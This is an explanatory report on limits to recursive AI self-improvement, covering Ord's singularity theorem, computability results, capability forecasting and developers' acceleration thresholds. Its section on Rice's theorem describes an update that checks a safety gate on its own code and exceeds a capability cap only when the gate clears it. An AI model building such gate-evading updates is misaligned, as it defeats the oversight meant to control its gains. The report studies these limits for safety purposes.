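However capable AI researchers become, they must finish one improvement before using it to make the next. In August 2026, Ord turned this observation into the clearest formal limit on self-amplifying AI progress. The limit concerns mathematical singularities, in which a quantity grows past every finite level before some fixed date. The usual equations for AI research can produce a singularity, although Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects one to happen literally.

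### Why continuous equations reach infinity

The standard model of returns to research is continuous, so each gain speeds up research at the moment it occurs. Suppose that the speed of improvement equals the square of the current level, A:

dA/dt = A²

If A starts at 1 and time is in years, the first doubling takes six months, the second three months and the third six weeks. As in the returns model with r above 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, here one year.

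For any other rule, with speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the date of the singularity, D:

D = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the sum is infinite, there is no singularity.

| Speed of improvement, f(A) | Growth of A over time | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | t² | No |
| A | e^t | No |
| A × log A | e^(e^t) | No |
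| A × (log A)² | e^(1/(D − t)) | Yes |
| A^1.001 | 1/(D − t)^1000 | Yes |
| A² | 1/(D − t) | Yes |

*Examples from Ord, leaving out constants.*

The returns model always uses a power of A, so any faster-than-exponential growth in it ends in a singularity. The third row shows that other rules can produce faster-than-exponential growth that stays finite at every date. The roboticist Hans Moravec found the same narrow zone between exponential growth and a singularity in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He also showed that a singularity can be far away. In his equations, an exponent of 2 produces one after one unit of time, but an exponent of 1.01 takes 100 units.

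### Ord's theorem

If improvements arrive once a year and each adds the square of the current level A, then A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five years. This growth is extraordinarily fast, but it does not produce a singularity, because only a finite number of steps can finish by any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true of a rule with even larger steps, and of a continuous equation with a fixed delay, like the one in Burtsev's model.

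A singularity is possible only if the steps themselves get shorter. Let Tₙ be the time that the nth cycle takes and ΔAₙ the gain it brings. Ord proves that A has a singularity if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

Capability A passes every level by a finite date exactly when the total cycle time ΣTₙ converges and the total gain ΣΔAₙ diverges to infinity. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many cycles finish by any date, so A is still finite then. If the total gain is finite, A stays bounded however many cycles finish. When both conditions hold, infinitely many cycles finish by a finite date, and their gains carry A past every level.

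If cycles shorten too slowly, there is no singularity, however large the gains. In one of Ord's examples, the nth cycle takes 1/n of a unit of time and multiplies A by 2^A. The times add up to infinity, so the process never reaches a singularity. In another, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A, yet there is a singularity. But having a singularity has little to do with how dangerous a process is. If the unit is a year and A starts at 1, the first process reaches a number with 620 digits in just over two years. The second reaches only about 70 after half a century, and its singularity comes after 101 years.

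The theorem avoids one problem with k, whose value changes when the analyst rescales the measure of capability. If A grows without limit by some date, its logarithm does too. But the choice of measure still matters when one scale has a maximum and another does not. METR's time horizon could in principle become infinite just because a system did the benchmark's kind of task with perfect reliability. Ord points out that such a system might still lack skills the benchmark leaves out, such as creativity or learning from few examples.

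### Solomonoff's shrinking cycles

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, considered what would happen if AI systems did the work of making computers cheaper. Ord retells the idea in discrete steps. Suppose computing speed takes two years to double. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

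2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The result changes completely if the cycles cannot keep shrinking.

| Years elapsed | Cycles keep halving | Cycles stop shrinking at one month | Every cycle lasts two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | no limit | 64 | 4 |
| 5 | – | 262,144 | 4 |
| 6 | – | 1.1 billion | 8 |

*Computing speed as a multiple of its starting value. Each cycle doubles it.*

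A minimum cycle length of one month removes the singularity but still allows a billionfold increase in six years. Solomonoff's equations were continuous and also included spending on AI systems. They reached infinity after 4.6, 11.1 or 21.5 years, with each tenfold cut in spending adding several years. He wrote that such infinities usually mean the equations are no longer valid. He still expected at least hundredfold growth before the 11-year date, enough to transform the world.

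### How much growth the limit allows

A ceiling on growth needs a limit on the gain from each cycle as well as on its length. If no cycle takes less than a time T, and none multiplies capability by more than G, then over a period t

growth ≤ G^(t/T)

with t/T rounded down to a whole number of cycles. The following table applies this to one year.

| Shortest cycle | Cycles in a year | At most 1.1 times per cycle | At most 2 times | At most 3 times |
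|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 4 | 1.5 | 16 | 81 |
| One month | 12 | 3.1 | 4,096 | 531,441 |
| One week | 52 | 142 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 6.5 × 10²⁴ |

With monthly cycles, a cap of 21% per cycle would be needed to hold a year's growth to tenfold, roughly the recent rate for effective compute. Without a cap, a single cycle could bring a gain of any size. The danger depends on how far the growth curve rises within a few months or years, and the theorem restricts only the curve's shape over an unlimited future.

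Early measurements cannot show whether a singularity is coming, because both conditions in the theorem concern the whole series of cycles. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, capability would multiply by about 310 in a year. It would never reach a singularity, however long the pattern lasted, though the first few months might look like the approach to one. A process that grew more slowly over those months could still reach one later. Ord adds that even without a singularity, AI that made research ten times faster would bring a decade of progress each year.

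### Which cycles have a minimum length

Ord's examples of feedback loops range in length from decades (developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology) to months (designing a better pretraining process) to seconds (changing the software around a model). He thinks it very unlikely that any of these times could shrink to zero. He finds it more plausible that growth would speed up until the cycles reached their minimum length, continue exponentially at machine speed, and finally level off.

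Of the software loops, pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, looks like the best candidate for a useful minimum cycle length. But its length is the number of calculations divided by the speed of the hardware, and a developer can reduce the number of calculations by using better algorithms or choosing a smaller run. Suppose a cycle lasts three months and each new model shortens the next cycle by 20%. After 12 cycles, or about 14 months, the next cycle would take less than a week. Ord expects training time to stop shrinking at some point but does not estimate where, so the present length of a training run is not a lower bound on the length of future ones.

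Post-training adjusts an existing model, often by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success. An update cannot use the result of an attempt until the attempt is over, so if a task takes a day to run, the feedback cycle takes at least a day. This gives a credible minimum cycle time for skills that a system can practise only on long projects, but it does little to slow improvement at short coding problems that a computer can check immediately.

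For the software around a model, such as its instructions and tools, the minimum cycle length is too short to give a useful bound. A gain of one part in a million every second would multiply capability by about 50 trillion in a year. That is implausible because the gains would run out while the model itself stayed the same. Ord reasonably expects this, but his expectation concerns the size of the gains rather than the length of the cycle.

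These loops also run at the same time, so a bound has to use the shortest loop that can sustain itself. Similarly, delayed neutrons slowed the Chicago pile only while the prompt neutrons could not sustain the reaction alone. Working in parallel can raise the gain per cycle, but it does not remove the minimum cycle length, because each improvement still has to come after the ones it builds on.

A rule could set a more dependable minimum cycle length than the technology does. Ord mentions enforced pauses at chosen capability levels and limits on monthly capability gains as possible restrictions. He also suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and post-training. An enforced pause would fix T only if it also covered the fast loops, and it would not fix G.

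### Physical limits

Physics limits how much computing a data centre can do, which might supply the missing cap. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, build on Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a one-gigawatt data centre could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second.

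That ceiling is very high. Davidson and Houlden assumed that training the first fully automated system would take 10²⁸ calculations. Even if each calculation erased a thousand bits, a one-gigawatt data centre using the minimum energy set by Landauer's principle could finish the training in about 30 seconds.

To connect computing with capability, Jafari and colleagues write

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ(t)

where I is capability, φ is a rate limited by power and equipment, and Φ describes how present capability affects further progress. They prove that there is no singularity if φ adds up to a finite amount over any finite time and Φ grows no faster than roughly in proportion to I. The condition on Φ is the very point in dispute. If Φ were I², a constant supply of power would still permit a singularity, as in the equation at the start of this section. A cap on power is therefore not enough by itself.

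The calculation of φ also assumes a fixed maximum gain from each bit erased. Better algorithms get more capability from the same computation, so this assumes a limit on the very gains that need bounding. Finally, Jafari and colleagues measure capability by how close a model's errors come to an irreducible minimum. This score has a maximum, so it could not become infinite under any equation.

### Limits from information and computability

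Other published limits are mathematically sound but restrict something other than useful capability. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) reports a proof by the data-compression researcher Matt Mahoney that the algorithmic complexity of a self-improving program grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest description that reproduces the program. If a program rewrites itself without outside input, the original program and the number of rounds are enough to reproduce any later version. Writing the number one million takes about 20 bits, so a million rounds add almost no information.

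But a program can become far more useful without containing more information. Given unlimited time, a short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible game. A rewritten version that played nearly as well within a second might be only slightly longer. Developers also supply new data and experimental results, which the argument excludes.

The computer scientist Hector Zenil's result has a similar exception. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), he found that language models that train on their own output cannot improve without limit unless they also build symbolic models or keep receiving information from outside. A laboratory that runs its models' code and trains on the results keeps supplying such information.

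*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proves that any finite number of levels of self-revision leaves a system in the same computational class. Such a class covers everything a machine could compute with unlimited time and memory. An old laptop and a future supercomputer belong to the same class, so the result does not limit speed or practical skill. The paper's more important result for safety is that no general method can calculate when a series of revisions will settle. A rule such as stopping after several unchanged scores cannot be right for every system, so a plateau in test results does not prove that self-improvement has ended.

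### Rice's theorem

A developer might instead check each new program before accepting it, but no general procedure can do this perfectly. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can give a correct answer for every program about whether it behaves that way. His theorem covers what programs do, not how their code is written.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) applies the same reasoning to an automated gate that accepts or rejects updates. Suppose a program that prints 1 is better than one that prints 0, and the existing program prints 0. Someone can write an update that runs the gate on its own code, then prints 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate is wrong whichever answer it gives, because it either accepts an update that is no improvement or rejects one that is.

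The same construction defeats a gate meant to enforce a cap on capability gains. An update could stay below the cap if the gate flagged it as dangerous and exceed the cap if the gate cleared it. Adding randomness does not help, even if the gate is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. Hiding the gate's code makes a bad update harder to find but does not remove it. Moser and colleagues also rule out the weaker aim of a search procedure that finds one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains any. They note that a gate that consults a human falls outside their theorems, although that does not make the human's judgement reliable.

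### Why a bound on one system is still possible

Rice's theorem concerns a single procedure that has to be right about every program, so it does not prevent a proof about a particular one. For example, a program with a counter that stops it after a million steps will stop, whatever else is in its code. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that such constraints limit recursive self-improvement but do not rule it out.

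A safety bound also needs to be reliable in only one direction. A gate that rejects every update without a valid proof of safety will reject many harmless updates, but it will never accept a dangerous one if the proofs cover the right property. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a system, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the change is beneficial. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate must miss infinitely many real improvements. Missing them may be acceptable for the sake of safety, much as the exaggerated reaction rate was in the 1946 ignition report. In practice, however, proofs about the behaviour of large neural networks in an open environment are far harder to obtain than proofs about a step counter.

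Time limits restore a full guarantee, but only about how updates score within those limits. Suppose a gate considers 1,000 proposed updates and allows a million steps to generate each one and a million more to run it. The gate can try them all in about two billion steps and report which ones score better. The self-defeating update no longer works, because it would have to run the whole two-billion-step check within its own limit of a million steps.

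The guarantee covers only what happens before the time runs out. In an example from Moser and colleagues, worked through here for ten tasks, the original program solves all ten but scores zero because it is too slow for the test. After one update, it solves one task quickly, eight slowly and one not at all, so its score rises to one while the number of tasks it can solve falls to nine. After five such updates, both numbers are five. For anyone trying to limit capability, the starting point is the more worrying part of the example, because a program that could do every task scored zero. Testing again with a longer limit would reveal the difference, but no fixed limit is long enough for every program.

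Limiting a system's resources avoids the need to predict its behaviour. If the confinement holds, a program with a budget of a billion steps cannot take more. But nobody knows the greatest capability that a given amount of computing could produce, whereas the energy in Castle Bravo's fuel set a limit on its yield. Until someone finds out, any estimate of the largest possible gain from a single cycle has to rely on the size of past advances.

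## Attempts to predict jumps in AI capability

Past advances are a useful guide to the next one only if people could have predicted them from earlier models. Developers and outside researchers have been making such predictions for several years, and enough of the outcomes are now known to check how accurate the predictions were.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

A well-known early attempt appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that actually follows. OpenAI fitted the loss of small models to the curve

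L(C) = a × C^b + c

where C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. None of the small models had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, and the final loss fell very close to the curve.

The company also predicted part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The published prediction, for the third-easiest group, was very accurate. Predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

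OpenAI made these predictions only for problems that every small model solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because the method averages the logarithm of the pass rate, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The method therefore cannot predict an ability that first appears in the large model, which is the case a safety analyst would most like to foresee.

Some trends also changed direction. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which models judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. OpenAI acknowledged that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

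### Why loss is easier to predict than ability

Loss is averaged over a huge number of tokens, so most irregularities cancel out. A test score depends on far fewer data points, and on more than the probability of the right answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the difficulty with multiple-choice tests to the probabilities that models give the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 20% and the most tempting wrong one 15%, while a larger model gives them 30% and 35%. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer but gets the question wrong. To predict the score, an analyst has to predict how both probabilities change.

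### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the small ones. The paper collected dozens of examples. In one, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a simple arithmetic test until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then improved sharply.

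Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on a test called Word in Context. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later passed the test with much the same design and about eight times the compute of GPT-3, so the developers had misjudged what the ability required.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring creates most of these jumps. If a task has L steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and the steps are independent, then

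chance of full marks = p^L

The following table applies this to a ten-step task and six successive models. Accuracy per step rises by about ten points each time.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

With all-or-nothing scoring, the first three models look almost useless and the last two seem to improve suddenly. A short test strengthens this impression, because on 100 such tasks the first model would score zero about nine times in ten, and the second more than half the time.

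The evidence for the reply is good where Schaeffer and colleagues could test it. When they scored GPT-3 models on arithmetic by counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden rise became gradual. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a harsher scoring method.

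A jump can matter even when the underlying curve is smooth. An experiment with nine correct steps and one serious bug may be worthless, so the all-or-nothing score is often the relevant one for automated AI research. The formula can help predict a jump if the analyst can measure accuracy per step very precisely. On a task of 100 steps, 98% accuracy per step gives a 13% chance of success, 99% gives 37%, and 99.5% gives 61%. The formula also assumes that a model never notices and repairs its own mistakes, but AI agents now routinely do.

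### What later work found

Other researchers found jumps that persist under continuous scores. According to *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), performance on two broad knowledge tests stays flat until a model's loss falls below a certain value, and then improves. The pattern also appeared with two continuous scores, including one that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had used. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that on a word-unscrambling task, continuous scores correlate so poorly with accuracy that even a perfect forecast of them would be little help in predicting accuracy.

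*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation that neither side had offered, which is that jumps can come from chance differences between training runs. Training starts from random numbers, and developers usually train only one large model of each size. The researchers trained small models hundreds of times with different starting numbers, then tested them on sums longer than any in their training. Most runs either learned the general method or failed badly, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Results still fell into two clusters when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous error score.

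They found a similar split in a real language model with half a billion parameters when they reset its last layers and retrained it 80 times. A version three times larger relearned the task reliably. Repeating this with a leading model would be too expensive, so no one knows how much leading models vary from run to run. If they vary in the same way, an analyst could at best predict the probability that a model will learn a given skill. For example, if a model of a given size has a 30% chance of learning to do some part of AI research, a developer whose first attempt failed could not assume that the next attempt at the same size would fail too.

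The original dispute therefore has no single winner. All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the published jumps, and some others are real.

### Forecasts of test scores since 2025

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable trends. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear pattern. Small experimental choices also affected the results. Measuring loss on a different set of texts could reverse which training data seemed better, and one test of common sense gave a clean trend in one laboratory's set-up but an erratic one in another's. The models in these studies were small by current standards, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods might overcome the problem.

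*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a method that does not assume every task follows the same type of curve. It trains a neural network on the records of many openly available models to learn how scores tend to develop. Its predictions on 66 tasks were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. However, the network needs a model's earlier scores on the task, so it extends a trend that has already begun.

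Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) came closest to a bound in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. For each amount of training compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of finished models should exceed, rather than the average score. They fitted the line of these scores to older models and checked it against models from the next three months. On four of six tests, the share of new models under the line was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics, new models exceeded the line too often because developers kept getting better results from the same compute.

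This result is useful but narrow, because the checks covered only amounts of compute that the older models had already used, and only a few months ahead. Across all six tests, the line's predictions were off by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a line that ignored compute, so knowing the compute helped less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues point out that a new training method could raise the whole line, and the analyst would find out when the next models scored above the old line. The mathematics result also means that a cap on training compute would not by itself have capped mathematical ability.

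Forecasts of what AI agents can do are rarer. In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicted scores for early 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. It forecast 55% for agents with simple supporting software and 85% for agents whose developers had worked hard to maximize their performance. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, close to the higher forecast.

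The score turned out to be a doubtful measure of ability. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or one in six of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the score correctly and still misjudged how well the agents could program.

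### Jumps in other technologies

There is a longer record of jumps outside AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group extended until 2020, examined 38 trends in areas such as ship size, bridge spans and explosives. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a quantity had been growing by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

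*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 discontinuities, which are jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Of these, 39 exceeded a hundred years. Many discontinuities came from trends too irregular to extrapolate confidently. Only 14 were both larger than a century and clearly outside the earlier trend, and these came from ten events. Nuclear weapons, for example, made about 7,000 years' worth of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive.

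Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one of these large, clear jumps. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so this percentage is not a fair estimate for technology in general, and the group itself treats it as a loose upper limit. It started from around ninety suggestions, many of them from members of the public (AI Impacts, 2019). *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count on LessWrong, found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of these met AI Impacts' stricter standard, as the post supposes, the rate would be 8%.

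Two of the trends came from AI. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by even ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AI Impacts also found no jump of that size when it compared the error rate of AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning famous, with the previous two years of competition results, but two years is a very short baseline for judging whether progress was continuous.

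Whether an analyst finds a discontinuity can also depend on the curve they fit. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships contains eleven jumps of ten years or more if the analyst extends straight or exponential trends, but none if they use a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising. This makes jumps in self-amplifying AI harder to identify, because the standard model of returns to research produces a hyperbolic curve when r is above 1. An analyst who fitted one to the data could find no discontinuity even during an explosion.

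### The recent record

Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sped up without an obvious jump. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI calculates that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The earlier pace was therefore about 8 points a year. A forecast that extended that pace from April 2024 would have been about 17 points too low by September 2026, which is a little over a year of progress at the new pace.

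This was far from a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. At 15 points a year, even a jump equal to ten years of progress would be 150 points, and the index rose by only about 41 in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. The faster a field normally moves, the larger a jump must be to count as a discontinuity under this method, so finding none in AI would not be very reassuring.

Scores on single benchmarks have risen much faster than the index. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments that people can all solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. The foundation reported 62.7% for OpenAI's new model on 3 September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

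That figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The foundation considers this harness the fair way to compare models. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a second harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory of the task. A forecast that specifies the model but not the harness could therefore be wrong by 37 points.

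If success in these environments requires a long run of good moves, the early score was a poor predictor of later scores, for the same reason as in the ten-step task. A model that scores 0.6% can be only three or four steady improvements away from solving most of the test.

Expert forecasters have erred in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI specialists and people with a strong forecasting record, concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Benchmark scores are easier to raise than real research output, so the experts may be less wrong about AI's practical effects than about its scores. But an analyst who treated their median forecast as a cautious estimate would have underestimated progress,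 which is the more dangerous error.

### Errors of timing, size and kind

These misses threaten a bound in different ways. Extending the ECI's old trend predicted that the index would reach each level later than it did, and the experts who underestimated benchmark progress made the same sort of timing error. A bound that does not depend on dates can still hold despite such an error, but a plan to have safeguards ready by a certain year may fail.

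Researchers underestimated how well new models would do in mathematics, because the same compute produced more ability than older models had led them to expect. Treating ARC-AGI-3's first score as a sign of slow progress would also have misjudged the size of a gain. Such errors directly affect estimates of k, the gain per cycle. The published calibration puts k at 0.56 for current AI research, so k would exceed 1 if the true gain were 80% larger. The ECI's pace changed by slightly more than 80%.

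An error of kind occurs when a new ability or method falls outside the trends an analyst follows. Hindsight Neglect is a mild example, because the trend pointed in the wrong direction. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, is a more serious one. Wei and colleagues report that it gave no advantage on mathematical word problems until models reached about 10²³ training operations, so tests on smaller models would have suggested that it was useless. If a method like this makes AI research more productive, it adds a feedback that the analyst left out, much as the designers of Castle Bravo, in the usual account, left out the lithium-7 reaction.

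Forecasters who miss a new kind of progress can also get the timing of gains wrong. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, appeared in the same year that the ECI began rising faster. If such training caused much of the acceleration, forecasters got the timing wrong because they didn't anticipate it.

### What AI researchers expect

The people who build these systems might notice such changes first. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former employees of leading AI companies and nine researchers from universities. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

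Most of the researchers, 17 in all, described much the same first stages, in which AI gets better at programming, takes over parts of research projects, and eventually runs whole projects by itself. After that, those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

Much of the disagreement was about which kind of ability would be hard to automate. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and many expected ideas to be the harder part. Two thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many ideas. Existing trends are a good guide to when automation will arrive if that skill improves along with programming, but are of very little use if it requires a breakthrough.

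Both groups had reasons to be biased. Company researchers see new models first, but some participants noted that firm believers tend to join these companies, which also have investors to impress. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism, and one said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The sample was also small and not random. The team invited 182 people, and it recruited ten of the 25 participants through personal networks and recommendations. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the reasons researchers give than of how many hold each view.

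Participants also named results that would change their minds, and the most concrete was a longer time horizon. One participant suggested that a 40-hour horizon was perhaps five doublings away and that its date could be predicted. METR cannot confirm that milestone with its current tasks, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Outsiders may soon have less evidence for predicting jumps in capability. Field and colleagues found that, of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. Twelve of the 25 participants mentioned competitive advantage as a reason for secrecy. If companies do keep these models internal, the results that forecasters most need will come from the developers' own tests.

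## Developers' tests for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set thresholds for AI that automates or accelerates AI research, and they check new models against them. They publish many of the results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany a release. The thresholds concern how much research AI can do by itself or how much it speeds up progress, and none is a value of k, the gain per cycle. AI could double the pace of research while the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself, as in the calibration that put the effect of one ECI point at 9% when 15% was needed.

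### The thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if the model can replace the company's research scientists and engineers, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The second condition requires that AI cause a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 met neither condition. It judged the model about as good at AI research as the earlier Claude Mythos 5 and "not close to substituting" for its research staff.

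Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, in which it has argued that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. If a model crossed the threshold, the company could no longer base that argument on the model's limited capabilities and would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. Evidence of that would be either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of models developed in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that speed kept up for several months.

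OpenAI does not deploy a model it rates High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model it rates Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, which matters because a model can start speeding up AI research long before the public gets access. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the basis of its approach to the most serious risks.

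Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, also has two levels. A model reaches one if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the other if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at a similar cost. The company said it would review a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, before using such models internally at large scale or releasing them to the public.

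Some of these conditions concern a model's capabilities, which testers can check before anyone relies on the model. The conditions about the speed of progress are met only after that progress has happened.

### Measuring a twofold acceleration

Anthropic measures its own pace of progress with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that it calculates itself. The company fits one line to the scores of models from before a chosen date and another to the scores of models from after it, then divides the second slope by the first. A result of 2 means scores are rising twice as fast as before.

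The result depends heavily on the date chosen for the break. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, placing the break at Claude Opus 4.5 gave slopes of 15.5 points a year before it and 28.8 after, a 1.86-fold acceleration. Moving the break to the next model in the series, Claude Opus 4.6, gave slopes of 15.7 and 67.4, or about a 4.3-fold acceleration. The second calculation rested on about two months of progress, so one unusually good model could account for most of it.

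Later estimates were based on more data. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a figure of 1.7 times from the card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5.

The most detailed estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR researchers examined internal test scores, records of computing and staffing, and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between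 March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

METR's figure is higher than the Haiku 5.5 card's because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, whose training ended between July and October. The unreleased models make it much harder to argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise not changed. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could make that argument.

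*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies, possibly because those companies have sped up less. METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. It also warns that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check.

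### How much of the acceleration AI caused

Anthropic's threshold requires the doubling to come from AI, so the company has to separate AI's contribution from the effects of other changes. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed over the same year without its models. METR therefore looked for other explanations and examined how much those could not account for.

It ruled out faster growth in training compute. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but METR thought AI's share had grown to perhaps 80% by October 2026.

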